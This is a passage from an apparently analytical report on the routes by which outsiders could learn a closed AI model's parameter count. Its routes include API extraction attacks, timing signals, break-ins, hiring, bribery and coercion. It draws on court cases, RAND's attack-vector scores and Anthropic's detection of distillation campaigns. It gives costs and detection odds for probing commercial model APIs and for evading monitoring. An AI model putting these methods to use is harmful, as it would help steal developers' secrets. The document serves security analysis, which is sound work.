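The researchers appear to have collected the figures from public sources. Their figure for GPT-4 is exactly Hotz's 8 × 220 billion. Their figure for ChatGPT is the published size of GPT-3, and it is almost nine times the number that other Microsoft researchers had printed a year earlier. The two numbers would probably match if both teams had looked them up in the company's records. Microsoft also has no evident access to the design of Anthropic's Claude. The 8 billion for GPT-4o mini may come from the news site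 TechCrunch, which OpenAI told that the model was in roughly the same tier as small models such as Llama 3 8B.

### Sizes that developers announced

A company can also disclose a model's size itself. At an investment conference in November 2025, Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. This was not a leak, because as head of xAI he could decide to reveal it. He gave round numbers in conversation and did not say how many parameters were active, but he is the most senior person to have given a size for a leading American closed model in recent years.

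Other developers have done the same in official announcements. In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, had nearly 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. Later that year Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max, whose weights it kept closed, had more than 1 trillion parameters.

### How Google discovered Linwei Ding's theft

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software for the graphics chips in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models that ran on them. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied Google's documents to a personal cloud account.

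The number of files in the prosecutors' allegations rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the second, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* from February 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the final count as 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages. The government claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

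About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in China, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. The pay was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company.

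Google monitored and logged transfers of data from its network, and only some employees could open the documents Ding took. He copied their contents into a notes program before uploading them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. Google first noticed his uploading on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not plan to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, which Google had not yet found.

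Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on the 26th. On 29 December Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in China, The Wire China reports. They searched the full history of his network activity only after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing a month before, and they discovered the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Security camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad.

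Google therefore took 19 months to discover the first upload, although it had been keeping the records that revealed the upload. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. Officers arrested him in March, on the day the court unsealed the first charges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

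On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. The judge later overturned half of the verdict, so that description is out of date.

American law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. Most of the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023, after he had finished the uploads on which prosecutors based the theft charges. Prosecutors argued that he had planned such a partnership all along, but Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and acquitted him of the espionage charges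 on 20 August 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had later developed an intention to make money from the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

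The judge upheld Ding's seven convictions for trade secret theft. Ding's lawyers had raised two objections that would also matter in a case about a model's size. They argued that many of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). They also told the jury that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports. The jury convicted him anyway, so the law can protect a secret that a developer shares with many of its own staff, and a person can be guilty of stealing it without finding a buyer.

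On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, adds nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500. (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* has a fine of $25,000, which looks like an error.)

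Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports that the prosecution had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months. Chhabria thought that too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. This description is compatible with the word "feeble" in his August ruling, since a person can steal systematically and still make poor use of the result.

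Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him in October 2026.

The trade secrets in the charges covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics chip systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. None was a model's parameter count. But the case shows that an employer may notice little even when someone copies thousands of pages. Google found Ding out because of his uploads and his second job, and someone who only memorised a model's dimensions would have left no uploads to detect.

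Telling someone a model's size can still be a crime. The statute used against Ding covers a person who "communicated" or "conveyed" a trade secret as well as one who copied it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that this would harm the owner. Without a file or a written message, they would probably need testimony from whoever was told.

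Ding received a lighter sentence than another engineer who took files from Google. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars before moving to Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing one trade secret. According to the US Department of Justice, he was also fined $95,000 and ordered to pay $756,499 in restitution, and the judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Levandowski did not serve the sentence, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

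### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI who worked on its chatbot, Grok. In August 2025, xAI sued him in a federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device in July, shortly after selling about $7 million of company shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, Li admitted in an August meeting with xAI's representatives that he had taken files. In September, the court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

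A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026. According to Cumhuriyet's *xAI'nin OpenAI'ye açtığı ticari sır davası reddedildi*, she found that xAI described misconduct by eight former employees, but none by OpenAI itself.

xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June, and did not allow xAI to try again. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She thought a different ruling could make companies liable whenever they asked candidates about their previous work, which they routinely do. CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* also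 reports OpenAI's statement that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

The suit against Li himself was still pending at the time of that ruling, and he denies wrongdoing. No court has made a final finding that he took anything unlawfully.

According to xAI, OpenAI wanted xAI's methods for reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, which improve a model after it has learned from text. The published accounts of the ruling don't list model size among the secrets. Musk told an audience of investors the size of Grok 4 three months after xAI sued Li, so xAI evidently considered that number less valuable than its training methods.

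### Hiring people who know

A rival can lawfully hire an engineer who knows a model's size. California law, which applies where most leading American developers have their headquarters, voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor. The engineer must keep the old employer's secrets but may use general skill and experience, including a sense of what model size works well.

An employer pays for someone's future work, while a person who bribes an insider pays for a breach of duty to a current or former employer. Hiring and bribery can be hard to tell apart from outside. A large signing bonus might reward ability or buy information, and an interviewer who asks about "the largest model you have trained" might be testing experience or trying to learn a parameter count. After Lin's ruling, a developer that sues a rival needs evidence that the rival sought a secret or knew it was receiving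 one.

Lawful job offers also exceed any documented bribe. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a competitor, but press reports described packages of a similar size for other researchers. A company that can spend this much on recruiting has little reason to risk prosecution to learn a model's size, especially when the people it hires may already know it. A buyer who can't hire them openly, such as an intelligence service or a criminal group, has more reason to pay a bribe.

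### What bribes have bought elsewhere

There is no confirmed public case of someone bribing an employee of a leading AI laboratory for a model's secrets. Three cases at other companies give an idea of the sums involved.

In 2014 and 2015 a senior aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman paid Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, for private information about users who criticised the Saudi royal family. American prosecutors said Abouammo received at least $300,000 and a luxury watch, which he tried to sell for $42,000. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors say one of his colleagues, Ali Alzabarah, looked up more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him in 2015.

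In 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada and offered a Tesla employee $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network. The plotters wanted to steal data and demand a ransom for it. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee then recorded further meetings with Kriuchkov for the investigators. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

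The third case is a sale of trade secrets. Peter Williams, an Australian who ran a subsidiary of the American defence company L3Harris, sold eight hacking tools to a Russian broker, who promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Williams admitted in October 2025 that he had received about $1.3 million. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the sanctions as the first use of a law that punishes foreigners for the theft of American trade secrets.

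| Company | Sum | What the payer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | At least $300,000 and a watch | Private data about users, over several months |
| Tesla | $1 million, offered but not paid | Access to the network, to demand a ransom |
| L3Harris subsidiary | About $1.3 million received | Eight working hacking tools |

We can't infer the price of a parameter count from these sums. All three payers wanted something they could use directly against dissidents, a carmaker or other targets. A model's size only gives the buyer an idea of a rival's costs and methods, which is probably worth less. The seller would also take a smaller risk, since disclosing the size in one sentence leaves fewer traces than searching users' accounts for months. These cases also include only those that the authorities discovered, and successful bribes that stayed secret might have been much larger or smaller.

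In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said he was sure people were trying to steal them and that they might be succeeding. He was talking about training methods, and he gave no example of a theft. A parameter count is even shorter, but a rival couldn't learn how to train the model from it.

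### Evidence of coercion

Governments have pressured people abroad by threatening their relatives. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said Chinese officials trying to make people return to China had threatened their relatives in the United States and China, and had arrested some of those in China to gain leverage. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over one such campaign, the stalking of a former Chinese official living in New Jersey. The organizers had flown his elderly father to the United States to urge him to go home.

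These cases show that the method exists, but the targets were people wanted by the Chinese authorities, not engineers with technical secrets. Some researchers have also faced pressure. In 2023 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter published details of contracts between a Chinese state scholarship fund and doctoral students at Swedish universities. The students had to promise loyalty to the state, and relatives in China acted as guarantors and could owe money if a student broke the agreement. The contracts gave the state leverage over these families, but they don't show that anyone used it to obtain research secrets.

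Pressure on AI staff can also serve to protect their employer's secrets, as in the best-known allegation of such pressure. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, so that they could not travel abroad freely.

The public evidence about the leading American laboratories consists of precautions and worries. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies had tightened their screening of employees and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. American officials often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work as a reason for concern. The law makes coercion easier, but it is not evidence that an agent has approached any particular engineer.

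Coercion may happen even though no cases are known. Someone whose parents are under threat has a strong reason to say nothing, and a laboratory that learned of the threat might keep quiet to protect the family. Coercion is therefore probably harder to discover than bribery. The Tesla employee who was offered a bribe could report it without endangering anyone except perhaps himself. The public record would look the same whether coercion was hidden or never happened, so nobody can responsibly estimate how common it is.

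### The danger of treating nationality as guilt

Fear of coercion can easily turn into suspicion of everyone with relatives in a particular country. From 2018 to 2022, the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage and related crimes. Several of its cases against academics collapsed. Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, faced trial for allegedly hiding ties to a Chinese university from NASA. In 2021 a judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. Hu's lawyer told Times Higher Education (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*) that the FBI had been under orders to look for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

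When the department ended the programme in February 2022, it said the name and the grouping of cases had helped create a harmful perception of bias, but it denied that prejudice had driven its decisions. The question of bias came up again at Ding's trial, where his lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Eslinger (2026), in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, reports that the judge rejected the claim.

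Nationality would be a poor test for theft even if the two were statistically related. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them from country X, and three employees are passing on secrets, two of them from X. An employee from X is then eight times as likely as a colleague from elsewhere to be passing on secrets (2 in 1,000 against 1 in 4,000). But a manager who suspected everyone from X would be wrong about 998 people and would miss one of the three culprits. These numbers are invented, but more realistic ones would give a similar result because thieves are rare in any large workforce.

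Such suspicion would seriously harm AI developers in particular. The think tank MacroPolo found that among top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A laboratory that drove away those who had studied in China would lose many of its best people, and some would join the rivals it feared.

The opposite danger is that people don't raise a real concern for fear of seeming prejudiced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned OpenAI's board about its security, said the company's human resources department had told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party, though this is only his account.

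A company can avoid both problems by looking at employees' behavior instead of their background. Ding had an undisclosed second job, sent confidential files to a private account and let someone else use his badge, any of which would be a warning sign in an employee from any country. Kriuchkov approached a Russian-speaking Tesla employee, the kind of person that screening by background would have singled out, and that employee reported him.

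## Cost and detectability of each route: expert judgement and security statistics

There appear to be no published figures on how often outsiders try to learn a closed model's size, how often they succeed, or how often the developer notices. The nearest substitutes are two expert studies by RAND, an American research organisation, and security companies' statistics on break-ins and insiders. Most of this evidence concerns the theft of far more data than a single number, so only some of it applies here.

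### RAND's estimates for the theft of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines who could steal the weights of a leading AI model and what it would take to stop them. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for the report. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and 12 were information security specialists from government or industry. The rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats.

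*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, individual steps that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The report gives evidence that most of them have already been used. It also sorts attackers into five levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
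| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal group, disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Foreign intelligence agency |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | A leading state's top-priority operation |

Each level of attacker has a matching security level. For example, a developer at security level 3 can probably stop attackers up to level 3. The paper makes a weaker claim about level 5, where a developer could plausibly say it stops most attacks.

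The experts scored the feasibility of each vector for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These are RAND's scores for the vectors closest to the routes by which an outsider could learn a model's size:

| Vector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the model through its API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
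| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A score roughly represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the 5 for social engineering doesn't mean a criminal group can usually steal a model. The score also depends on whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

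The scores are rough summaries of opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about side channels, suppliers and human sources. On attacks specific to AI, including extraction, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large.

### Which scores apply to a single number

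The scores for extraction are much too low for someone who wants only a model's size. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of each GPT-3.5-turbo model for at most $800, which is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attacker. OpenAI has since closed that route, but Li's test of obscure facts still works on any model that answers questions. If a model used 2,000 tokens on each of his 1,400 questions, at $25 per million tokens, the test would cost

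1,400 × 2,000 ÷ 10⁶ × $25 = $70

NightVision, at about $400,000, would take a level 3 budget.

The amount of data an attacker needs matters just as much for side channels. A signal that leaked one bit per second would take about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte of weights, but 41 seconds to leak an exact parameter count near 1.8 trillion. The attacker still has to get close to the hardware, so RAND's low scores are probably about right for every signal except response time, which any customer can measure.

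The scores for breaking into a network carry over better, because an intruder faces the same login page whatever they are after. The difference comes once they are inside, where RAND expects the size of the weights to make their theft easier to monitor or prevent. If a developer let no more than 1 gigabyte a day leave its servers, copying a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days. The parameter count fits into six bytes, so copying it at the same average rate would take about half a millisecond.

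RAND left model architecture out of its study partly because it is harder to protect than the weights. The architecture is small enough to leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. An insider could therefore reveal a model's size more easily than the scores for bribery and extortion suggest. The scores probably overstate how often anyone would try, since few attackers would take the same risks for a parameter count as for the weights. The leading developers also have better security than the average company the experts had in mind, so a break-in is harder than the scores suggest.

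### RAND's 2026 study of secrets that people can remember

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, including architectural designs. A parameter count alone is a borderline case, since it describes a model without explaining how to build a better one.

The team consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 attack vectors. Six of these are new, and five of the new ones concern what people know, say or leave visible. These five include the knowledge former employees take with them, and elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret without the employee noticing.

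The experts considered human sources the most serious threat. They also judged that even the weakest attackers could use several vectors, including former employees, exposed passwords and social engineering. In 2024, bribery had scored only 1 for the two weakest levels of attacker. These results are compatible, because a hobbyist with $1,000 can't afford to bribe an engineer but might meet one who has just changed jobs and talks freely.

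The panel of 20 was small for such broad conclusions. Three members had expertise in recruiting or manipulating human sources, and one in AI research. The panellists gave yes-or-no judgements, which the team converted to a five-point scale, so small differences between scores mean little.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list properties that make a secret hard to protect, such as being short, widely known inside the company and partly visible from outside. A parameter count has all three, but it describes only one model, so it is less valuable than most of the secrets they have in mind, like a better training method that improves every later model.

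That limits how much protection makes sense. At level 2, the team recommends sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, which costs little. Level 5 measures include on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the lost productivity, even to protect a developer's most valuable methods. A company seems unlikely to house its engineers on site just to protect a parameter count.

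### Would a size probe stand out in API traffic?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company noticed that other companies were misusing its API. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

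Anthropic noticed that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. Variations of one prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running.

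Anthropic gave no starting dates, so nobody can calculate how long it took to notice each campaign. It is also a party to the dispute, and it used the account to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek.

The volumes give us something to compare a size probe with.

| Method | Requests | Compared with the 16 million exchanges |
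|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 1,400 | 0.009% |
| Nikolić's famous texts | 123,000 | 0.8% |
| Logit-bias attack, for a width of 4,096 | 4.2 million | 26% |
| NightVision, median | 10 billion | About 600 times as many |

The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so three of them could have asked all of Li's questions without standing out. Nikolić's test is nearly as large as DeepSeek's campaign and just as repetitive. A developer might notice it if all the queries came from one account in a day. But Anthropic's detection tools might miss it, because Anthropic built them to find people collecting training data, and a long list of single words makes poor training data.

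NightVision is at the other extreme, because a developer could hardly overlook 10 billion requests made of random characters. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, so they didn't test whether a developer would notice. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this either when they measured OpenAI's models in 2024, because they had OpenAI's permission.

### How long intruders and insiders go unnoticed

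Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. In 52 per cent of all cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in the overall median to intruders who hide in equipment at the edge of the network, which ordinary monitoring often misses.

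Mandiant's sample leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered and those that companies dealt with on their own. The overall median also includes attacks by criminals who reveal themselves by locking files and demanding money. For someone who quietly looks up a model's size, 122 days is the better guide, but it may still be too short because the best-hidden intrusions are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

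Such an intruder doesn't need to stay for 122 days. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the median is 122 days, the chance of discovery during a one-day visit is

1 − 2^(−1/122) ≈ 0.6 per cent

With a median of 14 days, it would be about 5 per cent. The developer may still find traces afterwards, but Kutscher warns that logs are usually kept for 90 days, which is too short for long intrusions.

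ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports a much longer time, a mean of 247 days, from IBM's annual study of data breaches. That includes the time to both identify and contain a breach, and a few very long cases raise a mean far more than a median. IBM sells security products and can count only the breaches that organisations know about.

The most recent figure for insiders comes from DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), which reports that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident in 2025, down from 86 in 2023. This figure doesn't measure how long a dishonest employee goes unnoticed. The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, and DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees, sponsored it.

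Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* describes the sample as 354 organisations that had at least one material insider incident in the past year. This would exclude an organisation that never caught its insider. Careless or mistaken employees caused more than half of the incidents. Ponemon's (2026) *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* explains that the definition of an insider incident also covers outsiders who use a stolen password.

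None of these statistics covers an employee who tells a friend the model's size. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first upload, even though its systems had logged it. A spoken remark leaves no log, so the developer would probably learn of it only if somebody repeated it.

### The routes side by side

In the table, M marks an entry that someone has measured or documented in a real case, E an estimate and U an unknown. The legal entries are estimates based on the general rules, since there is no known ruling about a parameter count. The last column grades the evidence for the whole row.

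| Route | Money | Time | Access needed | Precision | Chance of detection | Legal exposure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Under $100 (E) | Hours (E) | Customer account (M) | Total within a factor of 3.2, on open models (M) | Very low (E) | Breach of contract at most (E) | Fair |
| Speed and price | Almost none (E) | Hours (E) | Customer account (M) | Active count within a factor of 2 at best (E) | Very low (E) | Little or none (E) | Weak |
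| Logit-bias attack of 2024 | $1 to $800 (M) | Nearly three weeks in one test (M) | Account with log-probabilities and logit bias (M) | Exact width, but no count (M) | U | Breach of contract, perhaps misuse of a trade secret (E) | Strong, but OpenAI and Google have blocked it |
| NightVision | About $400,000 (E) | Months (E) | Account with log-probabilities (M) | Count off by 65% on average, on open models (M) | High (E) | As above (E) | Fair for open models, none for commercial services |
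| Hardware signals | U | U | A program on the same chip, or physical access (M) | U for large models | U | Criminal, unless the attacker owns the device (E) | Weak |
| Break-in | Under $3,000 plus skilled labour, in one case (M) | 12 to 72 hours, in two cases (M) | None at the start (M) | Exact, if the intruder finds the right file (E) | 0.6 to 5% for a one-day visit (E) | Criminal (E) | Strong for break-ins, weak for sizes |
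| Hiring | A salary, or a bonus of up to $100 million (E) | Months (E) | An engineer who wants to move (E) | Exact, if the engineer tells (E) | U | None for hiring, heavy for seeking secrets (E) | Fair |
| Hearsay | None (E) | U | Someone who knows, or knows someone who does (E) | Anything from exact to badly wrong (E) | U | Depends on what the listener knows about the source (E) | Weak |
| Bribery | U for a count; $300,000 to $1.3 million for other secrets (M) | U | A willing insider (E) | Exact, if true (E) | U | Criminal for both sides (E) | Weak, from other industries |
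| Coercion | U | U | Power over an insider (E) | Exact, if true (E) | U | Criminal (E) | None from leading AI laboratories |

Most of the unknowns are in the rows about people, although those routes could give an outsider the most precise answers. Researchers can test an extraction method repeatedly on open models, but nobody can run similar trials of bribery, and people who bribe successfully keep it secret.

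### Two attackers with different needs

Suppose two rivals of OpenAI want information about GPT-5.5. One is planning how much computing power to buy and needs to know the model's size to within a factor of three. The other wants to copy the design, so it needs the exact width, depth, number of experts and other settings in the configuration file.

The first rival can run Li's test for about $70. It came within a factor of 3 for 86 per cent of the open models, though it may do worse on a model as large as GPT-5.5. A second method with the same margin but independent errors would help. Averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale divides the error by √2, which narrows the 90 per cent interval from a factor of 3.2 to

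3.2^(1/√2) ≈ 2.3

That is the best case, because the existing methods may share some weaknesses.

This rival has no good reason to break into a server or pay an employee, since either would risk prosecution for precision it doesn't need. A rough figure from an insider is also not worth much more than $70, because the test can provide one for about that price.

The second rival can't buy what it needs at that price, because the API measurements don't reveal the number of experts. It needs a file or a person who knows the number. A file would contain every setting, whereas an engineer might remember the width and depth but not all the others.

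RAND scores tricking an employee as moderately feasible even at level 1, but that is only the first step of a break-in, and OpenAI is better protected than the average company. Bribery becomes feasible at level 3. A budget of around $1 million is therefore a reasonable guess, about 14,000 times the price of the rough estimate. The rival would also be committing a crime, whereas getting the rough estimate would at worst break a contract.

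A state could try repeatedly. According to RAND, the leading states can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If ten of these operations targeted one developer, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

### Checking a source's claim against a cheap estimate

If someone who claims to work at OpenAI tells the second rival that GPT-5.5 has 6 trillion parameters, the rival can compare this with Li's July estimate of 4.7 trillion, which has a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A claim of 40 trillion would fall outside that interval. The 6 trillion claim falls inside it, but so would claims of 2 trillion and 12 trillion, which can't both be true, so the comparison doesn't confirm the figure.

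We can calculate how much the check is worth. Say that the rival starts out 50 per cent confident in the source. If the interval is sound, a true figure lies inside it 90 per cent of the time. A liar who picks a number at random between 0.5 and 32 trillion, with each doubling equally likely, lands inside it about 55 per cent of the time, because it covers 3.3 of the 6 doublings. After a successful check, the rival's confidence should be

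0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.55) = 62 per cent

If the figure falls outside the interval, it should be

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45) = 18 per cent

The check is therefore better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one. It exposes only careless liars, because Li's estimates are public and anyone who has read them can always pass by naming a figure near 4.7 trillion. If all liars did that, a source's passing the check would slightly reduce the rival's confidence, from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or 47 per cent, because honest sources sometimes fail.

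The rival could ask for more detail, then compare the claimed active parameter count with the model's speed and price and check whether the parts add up to the total. But, as with the leaked description of GPT-4, someone could have invented numbers that pass these checks. Until March 2024, the rival could also have checked a claimed width against OpenAI's API for a few hundred dollars, and an invented width would almost certainly have failed. No check that precise is publicly known for GPT-5.5.

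An honest source can also be wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "canary traps", false information that a company plants to trace leaks, among their measures for level 4. OpenAI could tell employees who don't need the exact figure that a model has 4.4, 4.9 or 5.3 trillion parameters, depending on their team. A rival that obtained one of these numbers and compared it with Li's estimate would find no sign that it was false. If the number later became public, OpenAI would know which team it came from. Any of the three would be accurate enough for a rival that needs the size only within a factor of three, but a rival copying the design would have paid for a wrong number and would have no cheap way to discover the error.
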